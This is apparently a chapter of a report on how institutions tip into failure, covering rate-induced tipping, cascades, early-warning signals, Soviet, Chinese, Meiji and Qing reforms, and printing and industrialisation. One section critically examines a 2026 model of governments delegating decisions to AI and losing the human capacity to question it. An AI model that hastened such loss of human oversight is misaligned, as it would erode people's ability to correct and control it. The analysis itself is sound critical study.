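Critical rates are often less clear-cut than in these examples. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a single critical rate can become a range when a system already fluctuates. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, show that the boundary between rates that cause failure and rates that don't can be a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Near such a boundary, a tiny error in measuring the rate could reverse the prediction. Even a well-researched official limit on the speed of change would therefore need a wide safety margin.

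### Cascades and tight coupling

These equations treat an institution as a single unit, but institutions depend on one another. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely. If each failed agency brings down an average of 0.5 others, one initial failure leads to about two failures in total. At an average of 0.9 the total is about 10, and at 0.95 it is about 20. Above 1, the failure can spread through the whole network. A few extra links can therefore cause many more failures when the average is already close to 1 than when it is well below 1.

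In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have serious accidents. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so operators have no time to work out what is happening. Nuclear power plants have both properties. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely stops anything else.

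AI could tighten coupling by removing delays that nobody valued as protection. Suppose a tax authority's software records someone's income incorrectly and sends the figure straight to a benefits agency, whose software stops the person's payments the same day. A caseworker who took a week to open the file might have noticed the mistake. Automated trading removed similar delays from stock markets before the Flash Crash of 2010. AI could also loosen coupling, for example by finding another way to make payments when a supplier fails.

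Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable is too strong for some organisations. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that crews ran complex, tightly coupled operations for long periods with few serious accidents, partly through constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. His categories are also hard to measure, and analysts often apply them after an accident. Even so, an agency that buys AI can use them to ask how long it could keep working if the system suddenly stopped.

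### Early warnings and their failures

A system with two stable states can show warning signs before one of them disappears. In the benefits office example, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 2 when a is 0 but only 0.19 when a is −0.38, so recovery takes about ten times as long. These longer-lasting disturbances accumulate, and the variance of x also increases about tenfold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes both signals, along with autocorrelation, the tendency of each measurement to resemble the last. In an office, the equivalents might be backlogs that take longer to clear after a holiday and payment times that vary more from week to week.

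The warning may come late because most of the slowdown happens near the limit. Halfway there, at a = −0.19, the recovery rate is still 1.36, about two thirds of its original value. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that when several variables interact, the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds that in some cascades, warning signals appear in the first system but not in the one downstream.

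The standard method for detecting these signals also assumes that conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. Ashwin and colleagues see no general reason to expect this, and rapid progress in AI makes the assumption harder to defend. A single large shock can also push a system out of its stable state without its recovery slowing first, so a cyberattack could bring down an agency whose records looked normal the day before.

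Field evidence is mixed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that beekeepers could not use the signal to anticipate the collapse of honey bee colonies. It also cites research on false predictions of abrupt sea ice loss and on the limited use of these signals in lakes. If such signals are unreliable in hives, where a thermometer can measure the temperature, they are unlikely to work better in a court system that publishes figures once a year and changes its definitions between reports.

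False alarms are a particular problem when failures are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of 1,000 agencies will fail in the next decade, and a test detects 8 of them but also flags 10 percent of the healthy ones. The test seems fairly accurate, but 99 of its 107 alarms would be false.

Whether that matters depends on what people do with the warning. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) notes that nobody needs a warning before taking a protective action that has no cost, but false alarms matter a great deal when the response is expensive. A weak signal might justify a one-day exercise in which caseworkers process claims by hand, but not closing an agency or cancelling its AI contracts.

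### A model of policy myopia

Few formal models deal directly with AI and government. One is in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to attend to visible crises and neglect less visible structural risks. Sahoo argues that governments will delegate more decisions to AI as they react to crises, lose the ability to question its recommendations, and then delegate even more.

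The model follows human decision-making capacity, C, from one year to the next:

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α if the capacity goes unused)

D is the share of allocation decisions made without human deliberation, δ is the yearly loss from delegation, and α is the extra loss from disuse. In a second equation, D rises as AI amplifies public outrage and as human capacity falls. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A government that delegated everything and never used its own capacity would lose 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 6 percent of the original capacity after 15 years and 2 percent after 20.

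In the main scenario, capacity falls below a threshold after about 15 to 20 years, and Sahoo argues that rebuilding it then becomes infeasible. Capacity reaches this threshold after 40 to 50 years if losses are slower, or 8 to 12 if they are faster. But the paper gives no number for the threshold and no exact formula for delegation, so nobody can reproduce the date from the equations alone, and it is best read as an illustration.

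The equations also don't establish that recovery is impossible. Capacity can't rise in the model because there is no term for hiring or training. Adding a training programme that restored more capacity each year than delegation removed could reverse the result. Sahoo claims that the system has two stable outcomes, with humans in control or AI in control, but doesn't derive them from the equations. He also treats the threshold's appearance in all three scenarios as evidence of robustness, but anything that keeps losing a fixed percentage each year will eventually fall below any positive threshold.

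None of the key quantities comes from measurements of governments that use AI. Sahoo takes δ from research on outsourcing, privatisation and people who rely on AI advice. The sources for α include *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an odd basis for claims about how institutions lose skills. Sahoo equates other estimates of 10 to 20 percent a month with annual losses of 60 to 95 percent, then uses 9 percent a year. Sahoo also assumes the amplification of outrage.

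A historical test using the US federal budget is also weak. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and describes the first figure as about 86 percent of federal spending. The government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5 percent. Even with the correct share, a decline in prevention spending would not show that officials could no longer challenge AI.

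The underlying mechanism is still plausible, because officials who stop making decisions may become worse at judging them. Unlike in the sudden failures above, capacity in this model declines smoothly. The threshold marks the point at which Sahoo thinks repair becomes too expensive, and he acknowledges that the model can't capture sudden institutional collapse. An agency could pass this threshold and keep operating for years, until the software failed and nobody could replace it.

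### What someone would have to measure

Each mechanism requires different evidence, and most institutions don't collect it.

| Mechanism | What someone would need to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How many others must abandon an institution before each user does | Anonymous surveys, and the order in which users left similar institutions |
| Two stable states | Whether the same level of support can sustain both a working and a failed office | Records of offices that failed and later got their funding back |
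| Rate-induced tipping | How fast demands change, how fast the institution responds and how large a lag it can survive | Time from the appearance of a problem to a working solution |
| Cascades | Which bodies depend on one another and how long each can manage alone | Supplier contracts and planned shutdowns |
| Loss of human capacity | How well staff make decisions without AI | Regular tests on past cases with the software switched off |

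Some evidence suggests that thresholds can be measured well enough to predict outcomes. Granovetter describes a study by David Dozier that recorded when each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. When women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. Above that level it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter cautions that some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance, which makes the predictions look better than they were.

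Dozier had many villages facing the same choice, but a country usually has one tax authority, and the largest lag it can survive is hard to discover without causing it to fail. Researchers could compare tax authorities across countries, but these differ in their laws, staff and software. AI may also change an authority's work enough to make last year's measurements outdated. Small, reversible tests, such as handling a sample of returns by hand for a week, could at least show how quickly staff recover and which tasks they can no longer do.

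## Reforms that held and reforms that ended in collapse

A government cannot safely test how much change it would survive, but historians can compare governments that came under similar pressure and met different ends. One common comparison is between the Soviet Union and China, which both tried to reform a planned economy under one ruling party, though only the Soviet state broke up. Another is between Japan after 1868 and China's Qing dynasty in its last decade, which both rebuilt their governments to hold off stronger foreign powers. Japan's new government survived, but the dynasty fell in 1912. Japan also changed faster than Qing China did, which counts against a popular lesson from such histories, that gradual reform is safe and rapid reform is deadly.

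### Two attempts to reform a planned economy

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, planners in Moscow set most prices and told most factories what to make. His first measures left that system alone. He put more investment into machinery and restricted alcohol sales, which cost the government a good deal of tax revenue. A law in force from January 1988 then let state enterprises keep more of their profits while planners still set prices. Managers raised wages, so households had more money but little more to buy. The budget deficit grew from under 3 percent of GDP in 1985 to about 9 percent in 1988.

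Gorbachev next weakened the Communist Party, which had made officials across the country carry out Moscow's orders. In late 1988 he closed most of the party departments that supervised industry. He held contested national elections in 1989, and in 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. The republics' new parliaments declared that their laws overrode Soviet law, and they began to withhold taxes. By official figures, national income fell by about 4 percent in 1990 and about 15 percent in 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, four months after a failed coup by hardliners.

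China started its reforms with farming. From 1978 it broke up the communes, leased the land to households, and paid farmers more for their grain. Farm output grew by 8 to 10 percent a year from 1979 to 1983, according to McKinnon's *Gradual Versus Rapid Liberalization in Socialist Economies* (1993). Factories owned by townships and villages then hired many of the workers whom farms no longer needed. Real output across the economy grew by almost 9 percent a year from 1979 to 1992.

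In industry, China used dual-track pricing, in which a state firm delivered a fixed quota at the planned price and sold anything beyond it at the market price. For example, a steel mill might owe the state 100 tonnes at 500 yuan each and earn 650 yuan for every extra tonne. Its planned customers would still get their steel at the old price. If the mill raised output from 120 tonnes to 200 while the quota stayed the same, the plan's share of output would fall from 83 percent to 50 percent without anyone abolishing the plan.

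The Chinese centre lost revenue too. McKinnon reports that government revenue fell from 34.8 percent of national output in 1978 to 18.5 percent in 1991. China avoided an inflationary collapse partly because the government could borrow the growing savings that households deposited in state banks. McKinnon considered this arrangement precarious and warned in 1993 that inflation on the Eastern European scale was still possible. A tax overhaul in 1994 later rebuilt the centre's revenue. The larger difference from Moscow was that the Chinese party kept its power to appoint and dismiss provincial leaders.

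Russia adopted shock therapy after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a sequence that comparisons with China's gradual reforms often get wrong. Shock therapy meant freeing nearly all prices at once, alongside privatisation, free trade and tight budgets. Russia freed most of its prices on 2 January 1992. Weber (2021), in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, points out that Gorbachev had attempted gradual, Chinese-style reform, and that radical price reform became politically feasible only after the Soviet state dissolved. Shock therapy therefore can't explain the Soviet collapse, though it may explain some of the suffering that followed. Weber blames it for a rise in Russian deaths without peacetime precedent in an industrialised country. Other researchers attribute part of that rise to the end of Gorbachev's restrictions on alcohol.

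### China's near miss in 1988

Weber, who interviewed many of the economists involved, shows that China's leaders had not settled on gradualism and twice prepared to free prices quickly. In 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang planned to raise the prices of raw materials and energy in one step and then let the market set them. Critics who had studied state firms argued that, because these firms couldn't sack workers or go bankrupt, they would pass higher costs on to their customers, and the increases would spread through the economy. Zhao withdrew the plan.

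The dual-track system let anyone with the right connections buy goods at the planned price and resell them at the market price. Public anger over this corruption grew. Zhou (2019) recounts in *How Deng's Drama Unfolded (Part 2)* that Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader, announced in May 1988 that the government would "run the gauntlet" on price reform.

The public reacted before the reform began. In the north-eastern city of Harbin, a bank run began on 25 July, and residents withdrew the equivalent of $3.38 million in three days. The city's biggest department store sold 200 times its usual monthly value of electrical appliances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic Buying Clears Shelves in Chinese City*. More bank runs followed in mid-August, after official media reported a tentative plan to free most prices within five years. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the government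 announced measures against inflation on 30 August. The government also raised interest on three-year deposits to between 20 and 26 percent, above the inflation rate of 17 to 18 percent, which gave savers a reason to keep their money in the bank.

Weber argues in *Escaping Shock Therapy* that the campaign for price reform itself set off the inflation. The Christian Science Monitor's *China discovers inflation*, written at the time, also blamed excessive bank lending and the printing of money to cover deficits. These explanations are compatible, because people with too much cash and too few goods to buy may all start spending once they expect prices to rise. However, "shock therapy" is a strong name for a plan that allowed five years. The episode is better evidence about expectations, since shoppers responded to the plan within weeks.

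The retreat in 1988 preserved the state's control of the economy but did not restore public trust. Inflation and corruption were among the grievances behind the protests of 1989, which the army ended by killing hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

When the government freed many of the remaining prices in 1992 and 1993, the market already set most other prices. Inflation rose, but far less than in Russia. The country had built most of its market pricing before it removed the old controls, so a measure that had threatened a crisis in 1988 had become fairly safe.

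### Why the Soviet Union broke and China did not

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and most of them fit the basic facts.

The most familiar explanation for why some reforms held and others ended in collapse is the order in which they were made. China changed its economy first and kept its political system closed, while Gorbachev opened politics before he had repaired the economy. His defenders argue that he had little choice but to open politics first, because party officials were obstructing economic reform and he needed public pressure to get around them.

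Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994), in *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe*, argue that the Chinese and Soviet economies differed too much for China's record to prove that gradual reform is better. China was a peasant society, and a farmer who moved into a village factory added output without any state firm having to close. The Soviet Union was urban and had too much heavy industry, so new firms had to draw workers away from old ones that the state protected. In a later paper, *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union*, Sachs goes further and claims that East Asian gradualism "could not, and did not, work" there.

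Vietnam was also poor and agrarian, and it freed its prices all at once in 1989 without hyperinflation or a deep recession. This supports the view that structure matters more than speed. Weber answers that the south of Vietnam had joined the planned economy only in 1976, so central planning was never fully established. But Vietnam's ruling party also stayed in control throughout, so the case equally supports an explanation based on political authority.

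The best evidence for that explanation is that dual prices worked in China and did great damage in the Soviet Union. In an example McKinnon takes from the economists Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, a railway-wagon factory can pay only the official price for timber, but a private housebuilder can offer slightly more. If nobody makes the timber mill deliver to the factory, it sells to the housebuilder and the country runs short of railway wagons. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny blame this kind of diversion for the fall in Soviet output in 1990 and 1991. Chinese mills had a similar incentive to divert timber, but officials could still make them deliver their quotas first.

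In *Stealing the State* (1998), the political scientist Steven Solnick compares the behaviour of Soviet officials to a bank run. Once some officials had taken state property without punishment, the rest had reason to take what they could before nothing was left. Like the public defections in Kuran's model, these seizures could spread quickly after years of apparent obedience.

The Soviet Union's federal structure gave officials other governments to which they could shift their loyalty. Each of the fifteen republics had its own government and a constitutional right to leave, and only about half the Soviet population was Russian. In China, about 92 percent of people were Han Chinese, and no province had a right to secede. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, Europe's three communist federations, all broke up. But the republics also made the Soviet collapse less disruptive. They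 already had courts, police and ministries, which took over many Soviet functions within weeks, and several of them, including the Baltic states, had wanted independence for decades. There was no ready replacement, however, for the system that determined where factories sent their goods.

Leaders' choices also mattered. Deng used the army against protesters in 1989, while Gorbachev allowed some violence in the republics but never attempted repression on that scale. Deng's authority also had drawbacks. *Reform at the Crossroad*, an account of Chinese politics in 1988, finds that his way of making decisions suited an increasingly complex country less and less. He was partly responsible for the price panic, but it took a leader with his standing to reverse course without a split at the top.

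The world oil price more than halved between late 1985 and the middle of 1986. The Soviet Union depended on oil to pay for imported grain, and Yegor Gaidar, who later ran Russia's price reform, put the lost revenue at the centre of his *Collapse of an Empire* (2007). The loss left Gorbachev with less time and money. But it is a weak explanation on its own, because Mexico and Indonesia also relied heavily on oil and neither state broke up in the years that followed.

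The centre's loss of control over officials seems the most convincing of these explanations for the collapse. The shortage of money and the federal structure help explain why the centre lost that control and could not regain it. Economic structure better explains why growth came so quickly in China than why a state would dissolve. But a comparison of two countries can't show how much each cause contributed, and statistical studies of the many post-communist reforms are better suited to that question.

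### Japan changed fast and held

In 1868 a group of samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the shogun in the name of Emperor Meiji. Japan was then divided into more than 260 domains, each governed by a lord with his own soldiers and taxes. Nine years later, the domains, the samurai's incomes and their monopoly on military service were all gone.

The lords formally returned their lands to the emperor in 1869, but most stayed on as governors. In August 1871 the government assembled several thousand loyal soldiers in Tokyo and abolished the domains. It gave each lord a private income worth a tenth of his domain's revenue and took over the domains' debts, which left many lords better off than before. It also took over the stipends the domains had paid their samurai.

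In 1873 Japan's government introduced conscription, which replaced the samurai with soldiers drawn mostly from farming families. The same year it began to replace taxes paid in rice with a national cash tax of 3 percent of land value. Samurai stipends lasted longer. They took up roughly a third of government spending, so officials first taxed them and invited samurai to exchange them. In 1876 they made the exchange compulsory and issued more than 170 million yen in interest-bearing bonds to over 300,000 people. For many lower-ranking samurai the interest was too little to live on.

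The reforms provoked repeated revolts. Farmers rioted against conscription and the land tax, and samurai rose in several western regions. In 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the government, led about 30,000 men from the former Satsuma domain against it. The war lasted most of the year and killed more than 10,000 people. It cost about 42 million yen, close to a year's revenue, and the government paid for much of it by printing money. The resulting inflation and the harsh measures that ended it in the early 1880s ruined many farmers.

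The order of these steps probably saved the new government. It had trained conscripts for four years before the largest revolt, and it had a national tax before it took on the cost of buying out the samurai. After farmers' protests in 1876, it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent, just before the Satsuma war began. The cut may have helped keep farmers from joining the samurai.

### The end of the Chinese examination

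The Qing court began its own reforms in 1901, after foreign armies occupied Beijing and imposed an indemnity worth several years of government revenue. It set up new ministries and a modern army and promised a constitution. Its most abrupt measure was ending the civil service examination, which had selected China's officials for most of 1,300 years.

The examination offered ordinary men a small chance of joining the elite. At least two million registered for each round of its first level, which had about 30,000 places. Those who passed gained tax exemptions and local standing even if they never held a government post. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase the system out over ten years. But on 2 September 1905, with Japan's victories over Russia as an example of what modern schooling could achieve, the Empress Dowager Cixi ended it at once. The memorandum she endorsed admitted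 that the government could not afford enough modern schools and had nobody to teach modern subjects in them, but argued that waiting would only delay the supply of trained people further.

Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, tested whether the abolition of China's civil service examinations in September 1905 drove people to revolution. Every prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had a fixed number of examination places that had hardly changed as populations grew. Some prefectures therefore had many more places per person than others and lost more when the examinations ended. If blocked careers made people revolutionaries, the number of revolutionaries should have risen more in these prefectures after the abolition.

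Bai and Jia traced 1,277 members of revolutionary groups to their home prefectures and compared 262 prefectures from 1900 to 1906. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in areas that lost a lot with the change in areas that lost little, which removes permanent differences between them. After the abolition, an area with about twice as many places per person became 7.7 percentage points more likely to have at least one person join a revolutionary group in a given year, a large increase relative to the average of 16 percent. In 1911 such an area was also about five points more likely to have an early uprising, against an average of 15 percent.

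Bai and Jia then tested other explanations. Areas with many places were no more likely to take part in the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, which suggests that they were not just more rebellious in general. Because these areas might also have had better political connections, Bai and Jia estimated the effect again using only differences in quotas that came from geography and from chance examination results in the early fifteenth century. For example, counties tended to form around small rivers, and each county received its own places whatever its population. The effect estimated this way was about twice as large.

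The evidence for blocked careers is more indirect, because nobody recorded the revolutionaries' family backgrounds or reasons for joining. Before the abolition, areas with more places produced more of the new men who qualified for high office. By 1907, when the government was choosing people with foreign degrees, that link had weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Studying abroad was mostly for the rich. Bai and Jia found less support for the ideas that existing degree-holders led the resistance or that the state had suddenly lost its ability to collect taxes. They kept the same interpretation in the version published in 2016.

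One weakness is the timing. The largest revolutionary group was founded in Tokyo in August 1905, a few weeks before the abolition, and it supplied most of that year's new members. Bai and Jia checked the months separately and found no link with examination places in July or August but a clear one from September. This helps, but two months is a short comparison period. The effect is also small, at about 0.4 extra recorded revolutionaries a year in an area with twice the places. These recruits could matter if they were organisers, but they were too few to overthrow a dynasty by themselves.

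Several other decisions contributed to the fall. In May 1911 the court appointed a cabinet dominated by Manchu nobles, which disappointed Chinese reformers who had expected to share power. That month it also took over railway projects in which local people had invested. In October soldiers of the modern army, which the reforms had created to protect the dynasty, mutinied at Wuchang. Province after province declared independence, and the revolt ended the dynasty.

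### Speed is a poor explanation

Speed alone does not explain why the Qing dynasty fell and Japan's Meiji government survived. Japan replaced its local governments, its army and its elite's incomes in nine years, while the Qing spent ten years on reforms that left much of local government unchanged.

Japan's reforms came in stages. The lords lost their lands on paper two years before they lost them in practice, and samurai had three years of warning before the compulsory bonds. A defender of gradual reform could cite this, but it supports a different claim, that a government can change a great deal in a decade if each step prepares for the next. That claim fits the models of rate-induced tipping better than it fits a simple rule against speed.

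Every prefecture lost the examination on the same day, so Bai and Jia could compare larger losses with smaller ones but not sudden losses with gradual ones. Their study therefore doesn't show that a slower end would have been safer. A ten-year phase-out would have let young men choose other training before they had spent years on the classics. But it would still have blocked most of the same careers eventually, and it would have given the losers longer to organise.

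The Soviet case supports fears of both rapid reform and delay. Political reform, including elections, moved quickly, and the centre lost control of its officials within about three years. Price reform was on Gorbachev's agenda from 1987, but he never carried it out, while shortages and the deficit grew.

### What the survivors had in common

Four conditions often appear in explanations of why some reforms hold. They fit these cases unevenly.

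| Condition | Soviet Union, 1985–1991 | China after 1978 | Japan after 1868 | Qing China, 1901–1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal capacity | Deficits grew, then republics withheld taxes | Tax share fell by almost half, but the state could borrow household savings | National land tax from 1873 | Heavy indemnities, with much revenue in provincial hands |
| Compensation for losers | Little that was planned, though many officials took state assets | State firms kept subsidies and planned supplies | Incomes for lords and bonds for samurai | Some posts for holders of higher degrees, little for candidates |
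| Replacement before removal | Republics could govern, but no market was ready to replace the plan | Markets grew beside the plan | Conscript army in place before stipends ended | Too few schools and teachers |
| Ability to reverse a step | Could postpone price rises but not restore party control | Abandoned rapid price reform in 1986 and 1988 | Cut the land tax in 1877 | Offered major concessions only after the revolt began |

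The clearest difference between the reforms that held and those that collapsed is whether they had a working replacement for the old system. This is also the easiest condition for a government to check in advance. Qing officials checked it by counting their teachers, but went ahead anyway. Fiscal capacity is harder to judge from a single figure. An observer who didn't know about the savings in state banks would have mistaken China's falling tax share for the beginning of a collapse.

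Even modest compensation may have limited the number of people who joined the revolts in Japan, though it did not prevent them. The bonds also gave former samurai a stake in the survival of the government that owed them money, and many found work as officials, policemen or teachers. The Qing offered its disappointed candidates much less, although they had no stipends to lose, and compensating two million people for a lost hope would have been difficult under any plan.

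The ability to reverse a reform can be dangerous if a government uses it to avoid a decision indefinitely. The Soviet Union kept postponing price reform, and the problem grew every year. China abandoned rapid price reform but kept expanding its markets, so the problem was smaller when it tried again in 1992.

A fifth condition, whether soldiers obeyed the government, fits all four cases at least as well. They obeyed in Japan in 1877 and in Beijing in 1989, whereas the Qing's modern army mutinied and Soviet units would not storm the Russian parliament during the 1991 coup. But this explains little, because a state whose soldiers have stopped obeying has already begun to fail. A state's survival is also a poor measure of success for the people its soldiers are fighting.

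### The limits of paired comparison

Four cases are too few to decide among five explanations and five conditions. The cases are also not independent. China's early success encouraged Gorbachev, according to McKinnon, and Japan's victories helped persuade the Qing to end the examination early.

Historians also chose these pairs because they already knew the outcomes, and the choice of dates can determine which country counts as a survivor. Accounts of Japan usually begin in 1868, just after the shogunate collapsed. The shogunate had spent its last fifteen years trying to adapt to foreign pressure and had failed, much as the Qing did. Comparing the shogunate with the Qing would show two collapses with different aftermaths, since Japan's next government held the country together and China's republic soon broke up among rival military leaders.

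The debate over Chinese prices shows how a badly chosen case can mislead the people making decisions. Advocates of rapid reform in the 1980s cited West Germany, where Ludwig Erhard had freed many prices in 1948 and a long boom followed. Weber (2021), in *Shooting for an Economic "Miracle"*, shows that this story left out the controls West Germany kept on rents, basic foods and important raw materials, and the general strike workers held that November over rising prices. The economist Milton Friedman told readers that Erhard had ended all wage and price controls in one weekend. Writers on these cases often have a position to defend. Sachs advised the Polish and Russian governments on rapid reform, and Weber is a committed critic of such reform.

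These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because the pressure on institutions in them built over years. Japan had four years to train an army between introducing conscription and fighting the Satsuma war, and China had more than a decade to grow markets alongside its planned economy. AI could change the work of a tax office or a law firm faster than people could be trained to run the replacement. It could also help governments design and test replacements faster, but it can't shorten every delay, such as the years a displaced professional needs to build another career. Japanese and Qing reformers could also copy institutions that already worked elsewhere. Japan borrowed from European armies and schools, and the Qing borrowed from Japan, but no country yet has long-tested institutions for governing with advanced AI.

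## How societies absorbed printing, steam and electricity

New technologies can put pressure on institutions from within an economy, much as stronger states pressed Japan and China to reform. Printing, steam power and electricity each took roughly four to seven decades to go from a first working version to wide use, and laws and organisations often took longer to adjust. Most of that adjustment came in small steps, but it was not always peaceful. In the case of printing, a church that had united western Europe for centuries split within a generation.

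### Printing and the split in the church

Johannes Gutenberg had a printing press working in Mainz, Germany, by about 1450, but he couldn't make it profitable. A printer had to buy expensive paper for a whole batch of books before selling any. Gutenberg went bankrupt, and so did his apprentices and the bank that foreclosed on him, according to the historian Ada Palmer in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026).

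Of the 1,811 European cities examined in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011), 205 had a press by 1500, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Estimates of how many books printers had produced by then range from nearly eight million to 20 million (Fourie, *What is an Incunabulum?*). Palmer said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the distribution networks that brought print to everyone still took decades to build, and that printing changed society in repeated waves over two centuries.

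Dittmar tested whether printing made cities grow. In the 1400s, the cities that adopted it before 1500 had grown no faster than similar cities, but in the 1500s they grew about 20 percentage points more. Since printers might have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway, he also used distance from Mainz, where only a few men knew the technique at first. Nearby cities got presses sooner, although they hadn't been growing noticeably faster. This method gives an effect of 78 percentage points, but the margin of error extends almost to zero. Ports gained most, probably because their merchants could make money from what they learned in printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping.

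The effect on the church came sooner. Martin Luther made his complaints public in 1517, and by 1520 his publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, also used distance from Mainz and estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530. The effect fell to 44 points in 1560 and 29 in 1600, perhaps because presses had spread and politics mattered more. Rubin's 2014 version reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

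Distance from Mainz may also reflect distance from the self-governing cities of the German Empire, which had their own reasons to defy the church. Of the 65 imperial cities, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Rubin adjusts for many differences between cities, but he can't rule out that politics caused some of the effect he attributes to printing. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that printed books were crucial in Germany during Luther's early years, but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

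The Reformation was a sudden break for the church, but worship usually continued. Many reformers were priests who already had pulpits in the cities they converted, and city councils brought in more reformers. England's monasteries were harder to replace. Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1540, mainly because he wanted their wealth and control of the church, so printing was at most a background cause. The monks had fed some of the poor, and parliament did not complete a national system of poor relief until 1601. Historians disagree about how much the monks had given, and so about how much the poor lost.

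Researchers also disagree about whether printing caused religious war. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls it plausible that printing contributed to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Dittmar argues that the religious wars can't be treated as independent of printing, because print was critical to the spread of the Reformation. The Thirty Years' War cut the output of German presses by about 80 percent and depopulated some cities that had flourished. In France, a flood of Protestant pamphlets provoked ferocious counterattacks, according to Fordham University's report of a lecture by Pettegree.

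A century passed between Luther's first pamphlets and the Thirty Years' War, and a settlement in 1555 kept most of the Holy Roman Empire at peace for about 60 of those years. *Religious Wars*, a Palomar College textbook, names the Little Ice Age as another major cause of conflict. This was a long cold period of frequent bad harvests, most severe from about 1600 to 1640. Printing probably does much more to explain how far the religious split spread than why war broke out in 1618.

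### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use in 1776, but steam didn't catch up with water as a power source for British industry until around 1830. Mechanised weaving also spread slowly. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. By 1833 it had about 100,000.

British workers gained little at first. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. He argues that the new machines required a lot of capital, that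 most savings came from profits, and that profits took a growing share of income until Britain had built up enough capital for wages to catch up.

This result depends heavily on the choice of wage series. Allen used Charles Feinstein's earnings figures, whereas Gregory Clark's series for building workers shows larger gains before 1840. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf object in *Unreal Wages?* (2019) that historians often multiply a day's pay by a guessed number of working days. Their series, based on men hired by the year, suggests that incomes began growing long before the factories.

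Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. The goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. A mill owner could therefore spend the same share of his sales on wages while his weavers could afford hardly any more bread. If Crafts is right, living standards lagged behind output mainly for reasons other than owners keeping the gains.

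### Luddites and Captain Swing

England's two best-known revolts against machines took place during this pause. The Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. The movement soon spread to cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire.

The Nottinghamshire knitters objected to employers who used the knitting frame to make shoddy stockings with cheap, untrained labour, not to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. In Yorkshire, the cloth finishers had lost their legal protection in 1809, when parliament repealed the old restrictions on machines in the woollen trade. In 1812 parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. Parliament then repealed the old apprenticeship rules in 1814. It had removed rules that might have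 slowed mechanisation long before it created effective new protections for workers.

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 involved more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farm labourers sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", burned barns and smashed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husk. Hand threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

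Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether these machines caused the riots. They located machines through farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale, and matched them with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without.

This comparison could understate the effect, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. These parishes had about as much unrest as others before 1830, but much less during the Swing riots.

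By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with less than 0.4 in a simple comparison. Most machines left no record, which helps explain why the larger figure is so far above the average of 0.3 riots per parish. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records captured one machine in nine everywhere, the 6.5 riots would be spread across nine machines, or about 0.7 riots each. This correction is rough, but it still implies a large effect.

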